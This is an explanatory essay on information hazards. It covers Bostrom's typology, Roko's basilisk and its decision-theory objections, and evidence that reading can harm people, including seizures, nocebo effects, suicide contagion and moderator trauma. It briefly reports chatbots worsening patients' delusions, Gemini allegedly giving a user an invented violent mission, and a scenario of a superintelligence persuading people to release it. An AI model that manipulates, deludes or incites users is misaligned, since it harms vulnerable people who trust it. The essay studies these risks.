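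In 2026 Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients whose chatbot use appeared to have harmed them, most often by worsening their delusions. Other patients had used chatbots to understand their symptoms or to feel less lonely. The true number harmed could be much higher, because the search could find only cases where a patient or relative had mentioned a chatbot and staff had written it down. It could also be lower, because the notes record what clinicians suspected, and the researchers had no transcripts to check them against.

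## What an information hazard is, and which kinds harm the reader directly

Some of the Danish patients became more delusional without attacking anyone. If chatbots harmed them, the harm came from what they read, whatever they did afterward. People online often call text that can harm its reader an "infohazard," short for information hazard. Nick Bostrom's original concept also includes information that endangers other people, but it excludes anything false.

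### Bostrom's definition and its limits

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information, or from the possibility of spreading it, when the information may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Because the definition concerns risk, it can apply even if no harm happens. Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards* gives the example of a paper about a technology that seems dangerous but turns out to be safe. The same post advises against applying the label to all biological research, because there should be some specific reason to expect harm.

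Bostrom leaves out false information because many of its harms are obvious, as when people wrongly believe that a carcinogenic drug is safe. He also leaves out harm caused by commands. A dictator who proclaims "Invade that country!" gives his listeners information, but the war follows because he has the power to order it. He doesn't count justified harm either. If the police learn where a criminal is hiding, that is a hazard only from the criminal's point of view.

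Bostrom's paper catalogs ways that true information can hurt people. He did not try to estimate how common or serious these harms are, or to weigh them against the benefits of knowledge. The fact that the catalog covers a piece of information is therefore no evidence that it is very dangerous, since the catalog covers both the design of a nuclear weapon and the ending of a film.

### Six modes of transfer

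Bostrom distinguishes six ways in which information can pass from one person to another and create a risk:

| Mode | Source of the risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Specific details | The genetic sequence of a lethal virus |
| Idea | A general idea, even without details | The idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb |
| Attention | Emphasis on something already public | Constant official talk of viral attacks, which suggests to an enemy that viruses make promising weapons |
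| Template | An example that people imitate | A bad role model |
| Signaling | What a statement or action reveals about the person behind it | A scholar who loses standing by studying a subject that attracts cranks |
| Evocation | The way someone presents the content | A vivid description that provokes a reaction a dry one would not |

The first two modes differ in how much work they leave to the reader. Someone with enough training may need only the idea, or only to know that someone else has made it work. Attention hazards are easy to overlook because the information is already available. But an attacker has many options to choose from, and a discussion of the best ones saves him a long search.

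Evocation is especially relevant to text-only AI. The patient in the earlier example felt dizzy after a chatbot vividly described side effects. A leaflet could have conveyed the same fact, probably with less risk of making her ill. Checking the two texts for accuracy would not reveal any difference between them.

### Information that harms the person who learns it

Bostrom also classifies hazards by their effects. Many of these types involve harm to other people or to institutions. For example, a health insurance market could collapse if customers learned their genetic risks and insurers did not. Other types harm the person who learns the information. This group has no established name, though Convergence Analysis suggests "knowledge hazards" or "direct information hazards."

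Temptation hazards harm people through their own desires. Bostrom's example is a recovering alcoholic who reads a vivid description of a fine wine. The description may be entirely accurate, and most readers could enjoy it safely. It is also an evocation hazard, since its vividness probably makes it more harmful than a bare mention of the vintage would be.

A psychological reaction hazard is the risk that information will cause sadness or some other painful state. Suppose that a dying woman's only son has been killed in a war, and a letter with the news is on its way. If it arrives before she dies, she will spend her last days in despair instead of dying in peace. Bostrom does not conclude that someone should hide the letter. The woman may need to change her will, and on some moral theories it is better to know the truth about what matters most in one's life, even when it hurts.

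Spoilers are a mild form of the same hazard. When work made Bostrom's father miss an important soccer game, he would avoid the news so that he could enjoy the repeat. But Bostrom's grandfather, who had watched the game live, could never resist dropping hints.

Neuropsychological hazards arise from the particular way human brains work, and an ideally designed mind would not suffer from them. They include seizures that flickering lights or certain patterns trigger in some people.

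Knowing something can put a person in danger from other people. Bostrom calls this a knowing-too-much hazard. When Stalin's second wife was found dead in 1932, apparently by suicide, officials attributed her death to appendicitis. Two doctors who had refused to sign the false death certificate were later sentenced to death in a supposedly unrelated trial. Knowing how she died put them in danger because powerful people wanted to keep it secret.

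### The believer and the sea water

A true statement can also do harm by combining with a false belief. In Bostrom's example, Bob believes that every sentence of a certain scripture is literally true, and he is determined to obey it. He has never noticed that it contains the line "Thou shalt drink sea water," so anyone who tells him about the line puts him in danger. The commandment is presumably bad moral advice, but the scripture does contain it, so what Bob is told is true. Bostrom calls this an ideological hazard, in which information leads someone astray because of their false beliefs or incomplete knowledge. The verse is dangerous only to people with beliefs like Bob's, just as the account of the wine is dangerous mainly to people with a drinking problem.

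Suppose that Bob instead trusts everything a chatbot writes, and it tells him that sea water cures headaches. This is not an information hazard in Bostrom's sense, because Bob receives the falsehood itself, rather than an accurate report about a book as in the first example. The chatbot did write this, but every lie conveys the truth that the liar said it. If that truth counted, the restriction to true information would exclude nothing. A chatbot would create an information hazard if it correctly quoted the scripture to the Bob in the first example.

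### Infohazards and cognitohazards in fiction and online

Fiction about information that injures its audience is much older than the term. Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Basilisks* traces the idea of a story that kills its readers to Ambrose Bierce in 1889. The best-known modern version is David Langford's "BLIT" (1988), in which people die from looking at certain computer-generated images. Such images became known as basilisks, after the mythical reptile that could kill with a glance. Langford's *comp.basilisk FAQ* describes a fictional online discussion group in a world where posting image files carries the death penalty in many countries.

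These stories often treat the mind as a computer and the basilisk as an input that crashes it. They differ on whether the victim has to understand the input. Langford's images destroy anyone who sees them, but in Piers Anthony's novel *Macroscope* (1969), a transmission from space begins as a lesson in logic and destroys only minds intelligent enough to follow it.

The SCP Foundation, a collaborative fiction project about a secret organization that contains supernatural objects, has separate words for these ideas. SCP Wiki's *Dr. Mackenzie's Glossary of Terms* defines a cognitohazard as something dangerous to perceive, through any of the senses, and an infohazard as something dangerous to know about. An infohazard can spread when one person tells another about it, whereas a cognitohazard requires direct contact. Neither definition requires the information to be true.

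Online, "infohazard" now has several meanings. Know Your Meme's examples include The Game, a joke in which people lose whenever they remember that they are playing, and a supernatural creature from SCP fiction. In *Don't use infohazard for collectively destructive info*, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed reserving the word for information that people would rather not hear for their own sake, such as a spoiler. He settled on "exfohazard" for information such as the DNA sequence of smallpox, which endangers society without hurting the person who reads it. A commenter replied that people in biodefense already use "infohazard" in Bostrom's sense, and that it would be fair to let them keep it.

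This disagreement can cause practical confusion. A company that says it has removed infohazards from a chatbot's answers may mean weapon instructions or descriptions that make patients ill. To prevent both kinds of harm, it has to consider what a malicious reader could do with the instructions and how the descriptions affect a reader with no bad intentions.

### True or false, enabling or direct

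It is clearer to ask whether the content is true, and whether it enables someone to harm others or harms the reader directly.

| | Enabling harm to others | Harming the reader directly |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | A pathogen's genetic sequence | An unwanted genetic result |
| **False** | A chatbot's invented mission | A forged safety notice |

A woman might learn from the unwanted result that she will develop an incurable brain disease, when she had decided not to find out. People might start to feel sick after reading in the forged notice that the air in their office contains a toxic gas. A different forgery, stating that a faulty machine is safe, would belong in the other column if a worker relied on it and injured someone else, because the table sorts examples by how the harm happens rather than by type of document.

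The invented mission is like the one that Gemini allegedly gave Jonathan Gavalas, which could have ended in an attack on a real driver. It fits its category less neatly than the pathogen does, because a genetic sequence is mainly dangerous when someone already wants to use it, while the mission allegedly gave Gavalas a reason for violence as well as a plan. It could also have harmed him directly by making him more frightened and deluded.

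Flashing images fall outside the table. Medical evidence shows that they can trigger seizures, but the harm does not depend on meaning and could affect someone who understood nothing on the screen. Bostrom includes such seizures in his typology, although a pattern of flashes is neither true nor false and so fits poorly with a definition limited to true information. The fictional term "cognitohazard" suits them better. Because a text-only system produces no images, any harm it causes must come mainly through the meaning of its text.

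### Why most AI manipulation falls outside the definition

Only the top row of the table contains information hazards in Bostrom's sense. Most AI manipulation belongs in the bottom row or nowhere in the table. A chatbot that confirms a delusion or invents a deadline spreads falsehoods. Flattery and appeals to guilt may contain no factual claim. If a user comes to regard a chatbot as a commander, its orders work much like the dictator's orders, which Bostrom also excludes from information hazards.

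A chatbot can mislead a user with only true statements, as in simulations by Kartik Chandra and colleagues. This fits Bostrom's category of biasing hazards, in which information triggers or strengthens a person's biases. An accurate description of side effects is also an information hazard if it makes a patient ill.

Bostrom treated manipulation by AI separately from information hazards. He classified the scenario of a superintelligent system persuading people to release it from confinement as an artificial intelligence hazard, because the threat comes from the system's own intelligence. In his account, the information hazard lies mainly in the research that makes such a system possible, not in what the system later tells people.

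There is a good argument for widening the definition to include false information, since people react to what they believe, whether or not it is true. Suppose a laboratory mixes up two samples and sends a healthy woman the result meant for someone with the incurable disease. Her first night after reading it may be as terrible as the other woman's would have been. Bostrom's definition excludes her letter only because the result is false. A developer who wants to protect users has reason to worry about both true and false messages of this kind, and a filter on a chatbot's answers often can't distinguish them. Bostrom's reason for leaving out false information is also weaker for chatbots, because the harm from a delusion that grows over months of private conversation is often not obvious, as the harm from a false drug label may be.

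The argument for keeping the narrow definition is that true information creates a dilemma that false information usually does not. A correct genetic result might help the woman plan her life, so withholding it could deprive her of that help. A mistaken result has no comparable value, and the laboratory can undo much of the harm by correcting it. A wider definition would also cover fraud and slander, which already have names, and would make it easier to call an unwelcome claim hazardous without saying whether it is true.

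It is better to keep Bostrom's term, "information hazard", for true information and to call everything in the right-hand column "content that harms the reader directly". That gives the two genetic results the same name without hiding the difference between them. Neither term adequately describes the invented mission. "Manipulation" is a better word for it, because its main danger was what it could lead a man to do to others.

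### Roko's basilisk

The most famous supposed infohazard is an argument about a future AI. A user named Roko posted it on LessWrong in July 2010. Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk*, which quotes the post and the reactions to it, explains the reasoning. It has four steps:

1. A superintelligent AI that wanted what was best for humanity would want people to create it as soon as possible.
2. People would do more to bring this about if they expected the AI to punish them for holding back.
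3. The AI might therefore have committed itself to punishing people who knew about threats to humanity's survival but did not give all their disposable income to reduce them.
4. The threat can influence only people who think about it, so they are the ones whom the AI would have a reason to punish.

If Roko's argument were right, reading it would put people in danger. It would be a knowing-too-much hazard, because knowing the argument would make the reader a target. It would also resemble ordinary blackmail, which, as Bostrom notes, cannot work on a target unaware of the threat. Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI with this kind of goal, and he was not trying to raise money for one.

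Roko used decision theory, the study of how rational agents should choose, to explain how a machine that doesn't exist yet could influence people today. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate. Each player gets $10 if both cooperate and $1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets $15. Under causal decision theory, which evaluates an action only by what it causes, each player should refuse to cooperate because refusing pays more whatever the other player does. A player who refuses gets $15 instead of $10 if the other cooperates, and $1 instead of nothing if the other refuses.

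If the players are identical copies of one program, they will make the same choice, so the only possible results are $10 each or $1 each, and cooperation looks better. Yudkowsky had proposed a theory in which cooperating is the right choice in such cases. Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) develops a similar one, in which agents choose as if they were setting the result of their decision procedure wherever it occurs, including in someone else's accurate prediction of them. The prediction and the choice match because both depend on the same procedure, so no signal has to travel back in time.

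Roko applied this idea to threats. If a person today could predict the future AI accurately enough, they would foresee its decision to punish and might obey. That possibility would give the AI a reason to be the kind of machine that carries out its threats.

Yudkowsky, who had founded LessWrong, replied angrily that people should not think about superintelligent blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive. He deleted the post and banned the topic for several years, which made the argument more famous. Many outsiders took the ban as proof that LessWrong's users believed the argument, but Rob Bensinger wrote in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* that they generally had not accepted it. According to statements reproduced on the Alignment Forum, Yudkowsky never thought Roko's version was correct, but he feared that some other version might work and saw no benefit to readers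 that could justify the risk.

### Why most people reject the argument

The simplest objection is that the AI would have no reason to carry out the punishment. Once it exists, hurting people for what they did earlier uses resources and cannot speed up its creation. This objection is decisive under causal decision theory, but less so under theories that recommend cooperating with a copy, because an agent that follows one of them might keep a commitment that no longer benefits it.

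Another obstacle for those theories is that people know far too little about the AI. The two copies can rely on each other because they run the same program, but nobody has a comparable model of a future superintelligence. In 2014 Yudkowsky wrote that no one on Earth, including himself, knew enough to become a victim of this kind of blackmail even if they tried. Without such knowledge, people's fear would be the same whether or not the AI later punished anyone. The AI would then do best to let them believe in the threat and never use resources to carry it out. This is the strongest objection because it holds even if Roko was right about decision theory.

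A person can also decide never to give in. Suppose that a blackmailer gains G if the victim obeys and pays a cost of C to carry out the threat if the victim refuses. If the victim obeys with probability q, the threat is worth, on average:

qG − (1 − q)C.

If someone never obeys, q is zero and the blackmailer loses C. An AI that could predict people well enough to blackmail them would also predict who would refuse, so it would gain nothing by threatening those people. Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) considers an agent that protects itself by committing in advance to refuse all blackmailers.

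A puzzle in *Functional Decision Theory* shows that an agent can cooperate with its copy and still refuse to pay a blackmailer. A homeowner hears a rumor of termites that would cost her $1 million. An honest and accurate predictor sends her a letter asking for $1,000, but only in two situations: there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not. When the letter arrives, paying seems attractive, because people who pay turn out to have no termites. But paying does nothing to the termites. If the chance of termites is 1 in 100, the average losses are:

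- Always paying: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990
- Always refusing: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

Functional decision theory recommends refusing in this case, but that is not a general proof. According to the Alignment Forum, nobody has shown that theories of this family give in to blackmail, or fully worked out how to make an agent immune to it. Yudkowsky and Soares also acknowledge that they have no general method for working out which facts depend on an agent's decision procedure.

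Another objection is that the AI in the argument is arbitrary. *Thoughts on Roko's basilisk* (2020) points out that one could just as well imagine an AI that tortures the families of people who did not help, or one that punishes everyone who did. This matters because some people fear the basilisk even though they think it extremely unlikely. Their reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that it is rational to live as if God exists because so much is at stake. Beth Singler compares the two in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*.

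A version with finite stakes is known as Pascal's mugging. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes it as a threat so enormous that it seems to justify paying even if there is only a one-in-a-trillion chance that it is real. Suppose someone considers the basilisk's punishment a quadrillion times as bad as losing their savings. At a chance of one in a trillion, the expected harm is still 10^15 × 10^(−12) = 1,000 times as bad as the loss, so giving the money away seems sensible. But if an AI that punishes helpers is equally likely, giving the money away creates as much danger as it removes. A believer can reply that the two chances are not exactly equal, but then the decision depends on a tiny difference that nobody can estimate.

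The argument can hurt people who believe it, even though the threatened punishment is very unlikely. In his original 2010 post, Roko mentioned someone who had been worried enough to have terrible nightmares. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, which defends a version of the idea, concedes that the AI Roko described will probably never exist, but advises anxious readers to stop and come back later. As with the verse about sea water, it is true that somebody made the argument, and learning about it mainly harms people whose other beliefs lead them to take it seriously.

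## Evidence that reading or viewing something can itself cause injury

The evidence of injury is strongest for flashing images, which have caused seizures and sent people to the hospital. It is more mixed for medical warnings, news stories, genetic results and disturbing material. Roko's argument gave at least one person nightmares, but nobody has found a text that would injure everyone who reads it.

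### Flashing lights and the 1997 Pokémon broadcast

People with photosensitive epilepsy can have seizures when they look at flashing lights or bold patterns. About 1 person in 4,000 has the condition, according to an often-cited estimate in *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy* (Jordan and Vanderheiden, 2024). Doctors test for it by flashing lights at different rates while recording the brain's electrical activity, so the evidence does not depend on what patients report. Estimates of the share of people who respond abnormally to this test range from 0.3 to 8 percent, but not all of these people have epilepsy.

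The lights have to trigger rhythmic firing in enough neurons in the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight. In people with the condition, the mechanisms that normally keep such a rhythm from spreading may be impaired. A larger flashing area is more dangerous because it stimulates more neurons.

In December 1997, a Pokémon cartoon on Japanese television alternated large red and blue fields 12 times a second for a few seconds. Afterward, 685 children went to hospitals. Of the patients who had seizures, 76 percent had never had one before, according to *Case of convulsive seizure developing during electroretinographic recordings*. Most did not know they were vulnerable, so they could not have protected themselves.

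It is less clear how many viewers the flashing itself affected. An official report concluded that more than 10 percent of all viewers had symptoms, including headaches and dizziness. More people sought medical help after news programs replayed the clip that evening. They may have reacted to the same flashes, or to news that the cartoon was making children sick. In 2001 Benjamin Radford and Robert Bartholomew argued that some children had real seizures but that anxiety and suggestion explained most of the other cases.

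Broadcasting rules now generally limit bright flashes that cover a large part of the screen to three per second. *Red‐light flashing pens and seizures in children* notes that seizures attributed to television fell in Japan after such rules took effect. Flashing content is harder to control on the internet. In 2008, people posted flashing animations on forums run by the Epilepsy Foundation. Jordan and Vanderheiden describe a journalist who had a seizure after opening a message with a flashing image. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 made it a crime to send such images in order to harm someone with epilepsy.

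None of these injuries depended on what the material meant, but Jordan and Vanderheiden mention a report of one person who could respond to just imagining flashes. A written description might conceivably affect that person, but a single report is weak evidence.

### Seizures from reading

Reading epilepsy is a rare condition in which reading triggers seizures. Patients may twitch around the mouth or eyes or begin to stammer, and some have convulsions. In at least one case, the content of the text also seemed to matter.

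*Occipital lobe epilepsy presenting as content‐specific reading‐induced seizures* (Kyper, Chorny and Tatum, 2026) describes a 19-year-old woman who had had three convulsions in a year, all while reading. Her triggers included a mathematics textbook and emotionally charged novels, among them *War and Peace*. Doctors recorded her brain activity while she silently read a new copy of *War and Peace*. Within five minutes the words seemed to float off the page to the right, and then she had a convulsion. She had no more seizures after she started medication.

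The recording leaves no serious doubt that she had a seizure while reading, but it does not show how much the meaning of the text mattered. The book had small, high-contrast print, and Kyper and colleagues think the format and the complexity of the text worked together. Doctors could have tested these separately by giving her an easy story in the same print, or by having her listen to *War and Peace* as an audiobook. Mental effort may matter more than any particular message, since *Epilepsy and Diagnostic Dilemmas* lists calculation and chess among the activities that can trigger seizures in susceptible people. Millions of people have read *War and Peace* safely, so the unusual factor was her brain.

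### Symptoms from warnings

The nocebo effect, in which the expectation of harm causes real symptoms, depends much more clearly on meaning. *Finasteride 5 mg and sexual side effects* (2007) reports a trial in which men with enlarged prostates all took finasteride for a year without knowing its name. Doctors told a randomly chosen half that the drug could cause sexual problems, "but these are uncommon." Among the 107 men who finished the trial, 43.6 percent of those warned reported at least one such problem, compared with 15.3 percent of the others.

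The warning was assigned at random, so it probably caused most of the difference. But the men reported their own symptoms on questionnaires, so the warning may have made some of them notice or admit to problems they would have had anyway.

Written warnings seem to have a similar effect. *The Nocebo Effect* describes a heart drug trial in which some consent forms mentioned possible stomach problems. Patients given those forms had a sixfold larger increase in stomach symptoms and in decisions to quit treatment. The forms varied by hospital, and the hospitals may have differed in other ways. The original 1987 report by Martin Myers and colleagues found no significant difference in serious complications such as ulcers, so the forms seem to have affected how people felt without damaging their stomachs.

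An analysis of 130 experiments, cited in *Identifying the psychological effects of nocebo education* (Görner, Spotts and Geers, 2024), found a moderate average nocebo effect of 0.52 standard deviations. If symptoms follow a bell curve, the average person who expected harm felt worse than about 70 percent of those who did not. But some of these experiments used more than words. In *Nocebo effects are stronger and more persistent than placebo effects*, for example, 104 healthy people received verbal instructions and also learned from experience to expect more pain. The effect was still present a week later, but a text-only system can provide only the instructions, not the painful experience.

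Results in people with long-term illnesses vary widely. *Nocebo effects in long-term health conditions* (Church, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 experiments, including these five:

| Patients | Suggestion or warning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 17 with asthma | A harmless smell could worsen asthma | A measure of airway inflammation rose; the change in symptoms was not significant |
| 83 with chronic neck pain | Treatment might not go well | Their pain did not improve |
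| 24 with Parkinson's disease | Their tremor would get worse | No significant effect on the group as a whole |
| 152 with back pain | Strong warning about acupuncture's side effects | 31 percent more reports, which could be due to chance |
| 116 psychiatric outpatients | Information about their medication's side effects | Patients who did not receive it reported more side effects |

The asthma result is important because the researchers measured a physical change instead of relying only on patients' complaints, but it needs repeating because the study had only 17 patients. The psychiatric result suggests that information can sometimes reassure people, though the researchers did not assign patients at random. Warnings can also fail to cause symptoms in healthy people. In one experiment in *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects*, people who read that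 a cream had a 60 percent chance of causing itching itched no more than those who received no such warning.

Some well-known estimates of the nocebo effect are too high because they count every symptom that follows a fake treatment. In COVID-19 vaccine trials, 35.2 percent of people who received a placebo injection reported symptoms such as headaches or fatigue after the first dose, compared with 46.3 percent of those who received the vaccine. *Frequency of Adverse Events in the Placebo Arms of COVID-19 Vaccine Trials* (Haas, Bender and colleagues, 2022) divides the first number by the second and attributes 76 percent of these symptoms after the first vaccine dose to "nocebo responses." But many people would have had a headache that week without any injection. To isolate the effect of expectation, the trials would have needed a third group that received no injection.

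News coverage can increase reports of side effects across a country. In 2017, New Zealand switched 45,000 patients to a different brand of an antidepressant. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* (MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie, 2020) found that the national monitoring center received about 6 complaints a month before the news covered the switch, 26 a month around the time of critical newspaper articles and 79 a month during later television coverage. Television may have had more influence because viewers could see and hear patients describe their symptoms. However, the stories may also have encouraged people to report symptoms they already had, and the earlier articles may have contributed to the later rise.

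Ordinary readers can experience a nocebo effect, but not reliably, and most of the symptoms are temporary. Acting on fear can be more dangerous than the symptoms. MacKrill and colleagues cite research that linked negative coverage of statins, which lower cholesterol, to patients in several countries stopping the drugs and to more heart attacks in Denmark.

### Suicides after media reports

Researchers call the imitation of suicides shown or reported in the media the Werther effect, after a 1774 novel by Goethe that people blamed for suicides among young men. The best modern evidence comes from comparing suicide numbers before and after news reports. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) pooled 14 studies of celebrity suicides and found that suicides rose by 13 percent (confidence interval 8 to 18 percent), typically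 over the next four weeks. When reports described the celebrity's method, deaths by that method rose by 30 percent, according to 11 studies. General reporting about suicide had no detectable effect.

These results suggest that the mere mention of suicide does not explain the effect. The effect was larger after the deaths of entertainers than after those of other celebrities, perhaps because more people identified with them. If people who would have died by suicide anyway switched methods, that could explain the rise in one method but not the rise in total suicides.

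An effect this large on a population can be tiny for the average person. At the American rate of about 14 suicides per 100,000 people a year, or 1.17 a month, a 13 percent increase for one month adds:

0.13 × 1.17 ≈ 0.15 deaths per 100,000 people.

That is one additional death per 660,000 people, or about 500 in a country of 330 million. Almost everyone who reads about the celebrity is unharmed. The danger is probably concentrated among people who already have suicidal thoughts, since smaller studies have found that they are especially likely to feel worse after these stories.

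Some doubt remains about whether the reports caused the deaths, because nobody can randomly assign a country to hear about a celebrity's death. Results also varied widely between studies, and some studies that found no effect may not have been published. When Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues included weaker studies, the estimated increase fell from 13 percent to 10 percent. Still, Domaradzki reviewed 108 papers in *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?* (2021) and concluded that most support a causal effect.

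Changes in reporting provide another kind of evidence. In 1987, after suicide prevention experts asked Vienna's newspapers to change how they covered subway suicides, the number of suicides and attempts in the subway fell from 19 in the first half of the year to 3 in the second. *Strategies for Reducing Suicide at Railroads* notes that the numbers stayed low for years, although this does not prove that the change in coverage caused the drop.

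### Stories about coping and the dispute over *13 Reasons Why*

Stories about people who overcome a suicidal crisis may reduce suicidal thoughts and save lives. Researchers call this the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who is talked out of suicide. According to *Effects of media stories featuring coping with suicidal crises on psychiatric patients*, the first study of the effect found fewer suicides after such stories, and a few randomized trials then tested whether they reduce suicidal thoughts. *Experiences of suicide survivors of sharing their stories about suicidality* cites an analysis in which vulnerable people benefited most, so the people most at risk from harmful stories about suicide may also gain the most from these.

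Newer research also suggests that the effect depends on the message. Hawley, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues (2022), in *Is the narrative the message?*, found that suicides tended to rise after harmful narratives and fall after protective ones. In 2021, researchers linked a song by the rapper Logic, titled with the number of a suicide hotline, to about 245 fewer deaths than expected in the United States in the weeks it got the most attention. As with the evidence for lives lost, the weakness of this evidence is that nobody can know what would have happened without the song.

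Studies of the Netflix series *13 Reasons Why* (2017), about a teenage girl's suicide, show how difficult it is to measure such effects. Jeffrey Bridge and colleagues estimated that 195 more American children and teenagers than expected died by suicide in the nine months after its release. The increase was statistically significant only among boys. *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide* (Romer, 2020) used the same data but adjusted for the long-term rise in youth suicide, and found that the increase among boys in April, just after the release, was no larger than the one in March. Suicides among girls rose slightly in April, but that rise could easily be due to chance.

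Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Comment*, answered that boys could identify with the main character's distress, and that boys account for most suicides in this age group. They also thought that advertising for *13 Reasons Why* might explain the rise in March. Romer objected in *Reanalysis of the effects of "13 Reasons Why"* (2020) that, if so, the advertising would be about as dangerous as the show.

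Data from elsewhere are inconclusive. *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality* describes a study from Ontario that found 40 more suicides than expected among people under 30, an 18 percent increase, but no increase in suicides by the method the series depicted. It also describes a later analysis by Romer of American data from 2013 to 2018, which again found no effect. The series may have contributed to some deaths, but the evidence is much weaker than it is for news about celebrity suicides.

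### Unwelcome genetic results

Huntington's disease gradually damages a person's movement, thinking and emotions. A child of someone with the gene has a 50 percent chance of inheriting it, and anyone who inherits it will develop the disease unless they die of something else first, as *Quality of Life in Prodromal HD* explains. There is no cure. A positive test is therefore some of the worst news a person can get, and when testing became possible, many experts feared that it would lead to despair or suicide.

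In 1992 Sandi Wiggins and colleagues published a Canadian study that followed 135 people at risk of Huntington's disease for a year. Tests showed an increased risk for 37 and a decreased risk for 58, while the other 40 got no clear result or chose not to be tested. After a year, the people told their risk was higher were no more distressed than before the test, and both groups with clear results were less depressed than the group that learned nothing new. This suggests that uncertainty was itself a burden. *Psychological interventions for individuals affected by Huntington's disease* also links distress among people at risk to not knowing.

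In 1999 Elisabeth Almqvist and colleagues reported a larger survey, covering 4,527 people who had taken the test at clinics around the world. Of these, 44 later attempted suicide, died by suicide or needed psychiatric hospitalization. All five people who died by suicide already had signs of the disease, so their illness may have contributed more to their deaths than the test did. The clinics may not have learned of every case.

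These people differed from typical recipients of bad news, since most people at risk never take the test, and those who do may expect to cope well. They also had help, such as the counseling from a geneticist, a psychologist and a neurologist at the clinic described in *1993–2014* (Mandich, Lamp and colleagues, 2017). *Psychosocial Impacts of Huntington's Disease on Individuals, Relatives and Family Systems* reports that even with such help, the test may increase hopelessness or suicidal thoughts in some people, and hopelessness in their partners.

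The results are evidence against the idea that people who choose to receive terrible news are usually devastated by it. They provide little evidence about how the news would affect someone who asks a chatbot to interpret a file of genetic data out of curiosity and learns about the disease while alone.

### People who review disturbing material for a living

Content moderators check what other people post online, and some view violence and abuse every working day. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a moderator who developed post-traumatic stress disorder, which shows that this can happen but doesn't establish how often it does.

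Surveys suggest that the amount of exposure matters. In 2024 Ruth Spence and colleagues found that moderators who saw distressing material more often tended to report more distress and more symptoms of trauma. The survey measured exposure and health at the same time, so it cannot show which came first, and it left out moderators who had already quit because of the work. Working conditions may also contribute to distress. According to *When Testing AI Tests Us*, moderators who talked to their colleagues were less distressed, and some contract workers lacked the insurance to see a psychiatrist.

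Similarly, American psychiatry's diagnostic manual doesn't count viewing traumatic events through electronic media as exposure that can cause post-traumatic stress disorder, unless the viewing is part of a person's job. The rule reflects a judgment that occasional viewing is much less dangerous than repeated exposure that people can't easily avoid.

Most moderators see images and video as well as text, so it is hard to tell how much of the harm comes from words. In a rare text-only case, workers in Kenya read and labeled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence to help OpenAI build a safety filter. *Time* reported in January 2023 that all four workers it interviewed said the job had mentally scarred them, and one described recurring visions after reading a graphic passage. Four interviews cannot establish how common such injuries were, but they suggest that written descriptions alone can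 injure some people.

### Whether a text could injure any reader

No known text reliably injures an ordinary reader. The nocebo effect comes closest, but the more serious injuries happen to people who have unusual brains, are already in crisis or have been exposed for months.

History is some evidence that no such text exists. People have been reading for about 5,000 years, and if a short passage had injured most of its readers, somebody would have noticed. But humans have tried only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the number of different 100-word sequences is:

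10,000^100 = 10^400.

Most possible texts are nonsense, but the rest still far outnumber the texts people have written. An AI might therefore be able to find something that human writers have missed.

The best argument that reading or viewing something could itself cause injury comes from image classifiers, the programs that identify objects in pictures. An adversarial example is an input designed to make such a program fail. To create one, an attacker with access to the classifier calculates how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the score for a wrong answer, then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises that score. The attacker can repeat this until the program gives the wrong answer. In an example from *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a classifier correctly recognized a panda, but after changes that a person would hardly notice, it labeled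 the animal a gibbon with high confidence.

Nobody can do this calculation for a human brain. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) explains that people's answers vary from one occasion to the next and depend on what they have just seen. It also says that a brain does not provide the measurements that guide the attack. An attacker can instead design an image to fool several artificial networks and hope that it also works on people. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) showed that such images could lead people to make mistakes after only a brief glimpse. In 2023 Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues found a slight influence even when people could look for as long as they liked.

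These experiments show that people and machines share some weaknesses, but a wrong answer about a picture isn't an injury. Optical illusions fool almost everyone and very rarely hurt anyone. Injuring a reader would take a much larger effect than confusing one.

Language models may make it easier to search for unusual text. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* found that activity inside these models corresponds to activity in the brain when both process the same text, and that the match is closer in larger models. In 2024 Greta Tuckute and colleagues used a language model to select sentences predicted to strongly activate or quiet the brain's language areas. In new participants, the sentences chosen to activate those areas produced a response about 86 percent stronger than ordinary sentences did. These sentences tended to be surprising or oddly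 constructed. Reading them harmed no one, and stronger activity in a language area is a normal response to difficult text.

A system searching for harmful text in this way would also need a measure of harm to guide it, and serious injuries are too rare to provide one quickly. Suppose an ordinary message precedes an injury in 1 of 100,000 readers, and a new version doubles that rate. Researchers would need about 2.3 million readers for each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A chatbot company has enough users for this comparison, but it could repeat the test for only a small number of messages, and nobody could ethically run it on purpose. A nocebo symptom such as nausea is common enough to measure in far fewer people, so a search for words that make people feel slightly ill is more realistic.

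Text also gives people more time to protect themselves than video does. A person needs at least 160 milliseconds to react to something on a screen, and Jordan and Vanderheiden calculate that a fast video could show nine frames in that time. A reader typically takes in less than one word in the same period. Someone who starts to feel frightened or sick can usually stop reading before the text has had much effect, although a delusional person may not want to.

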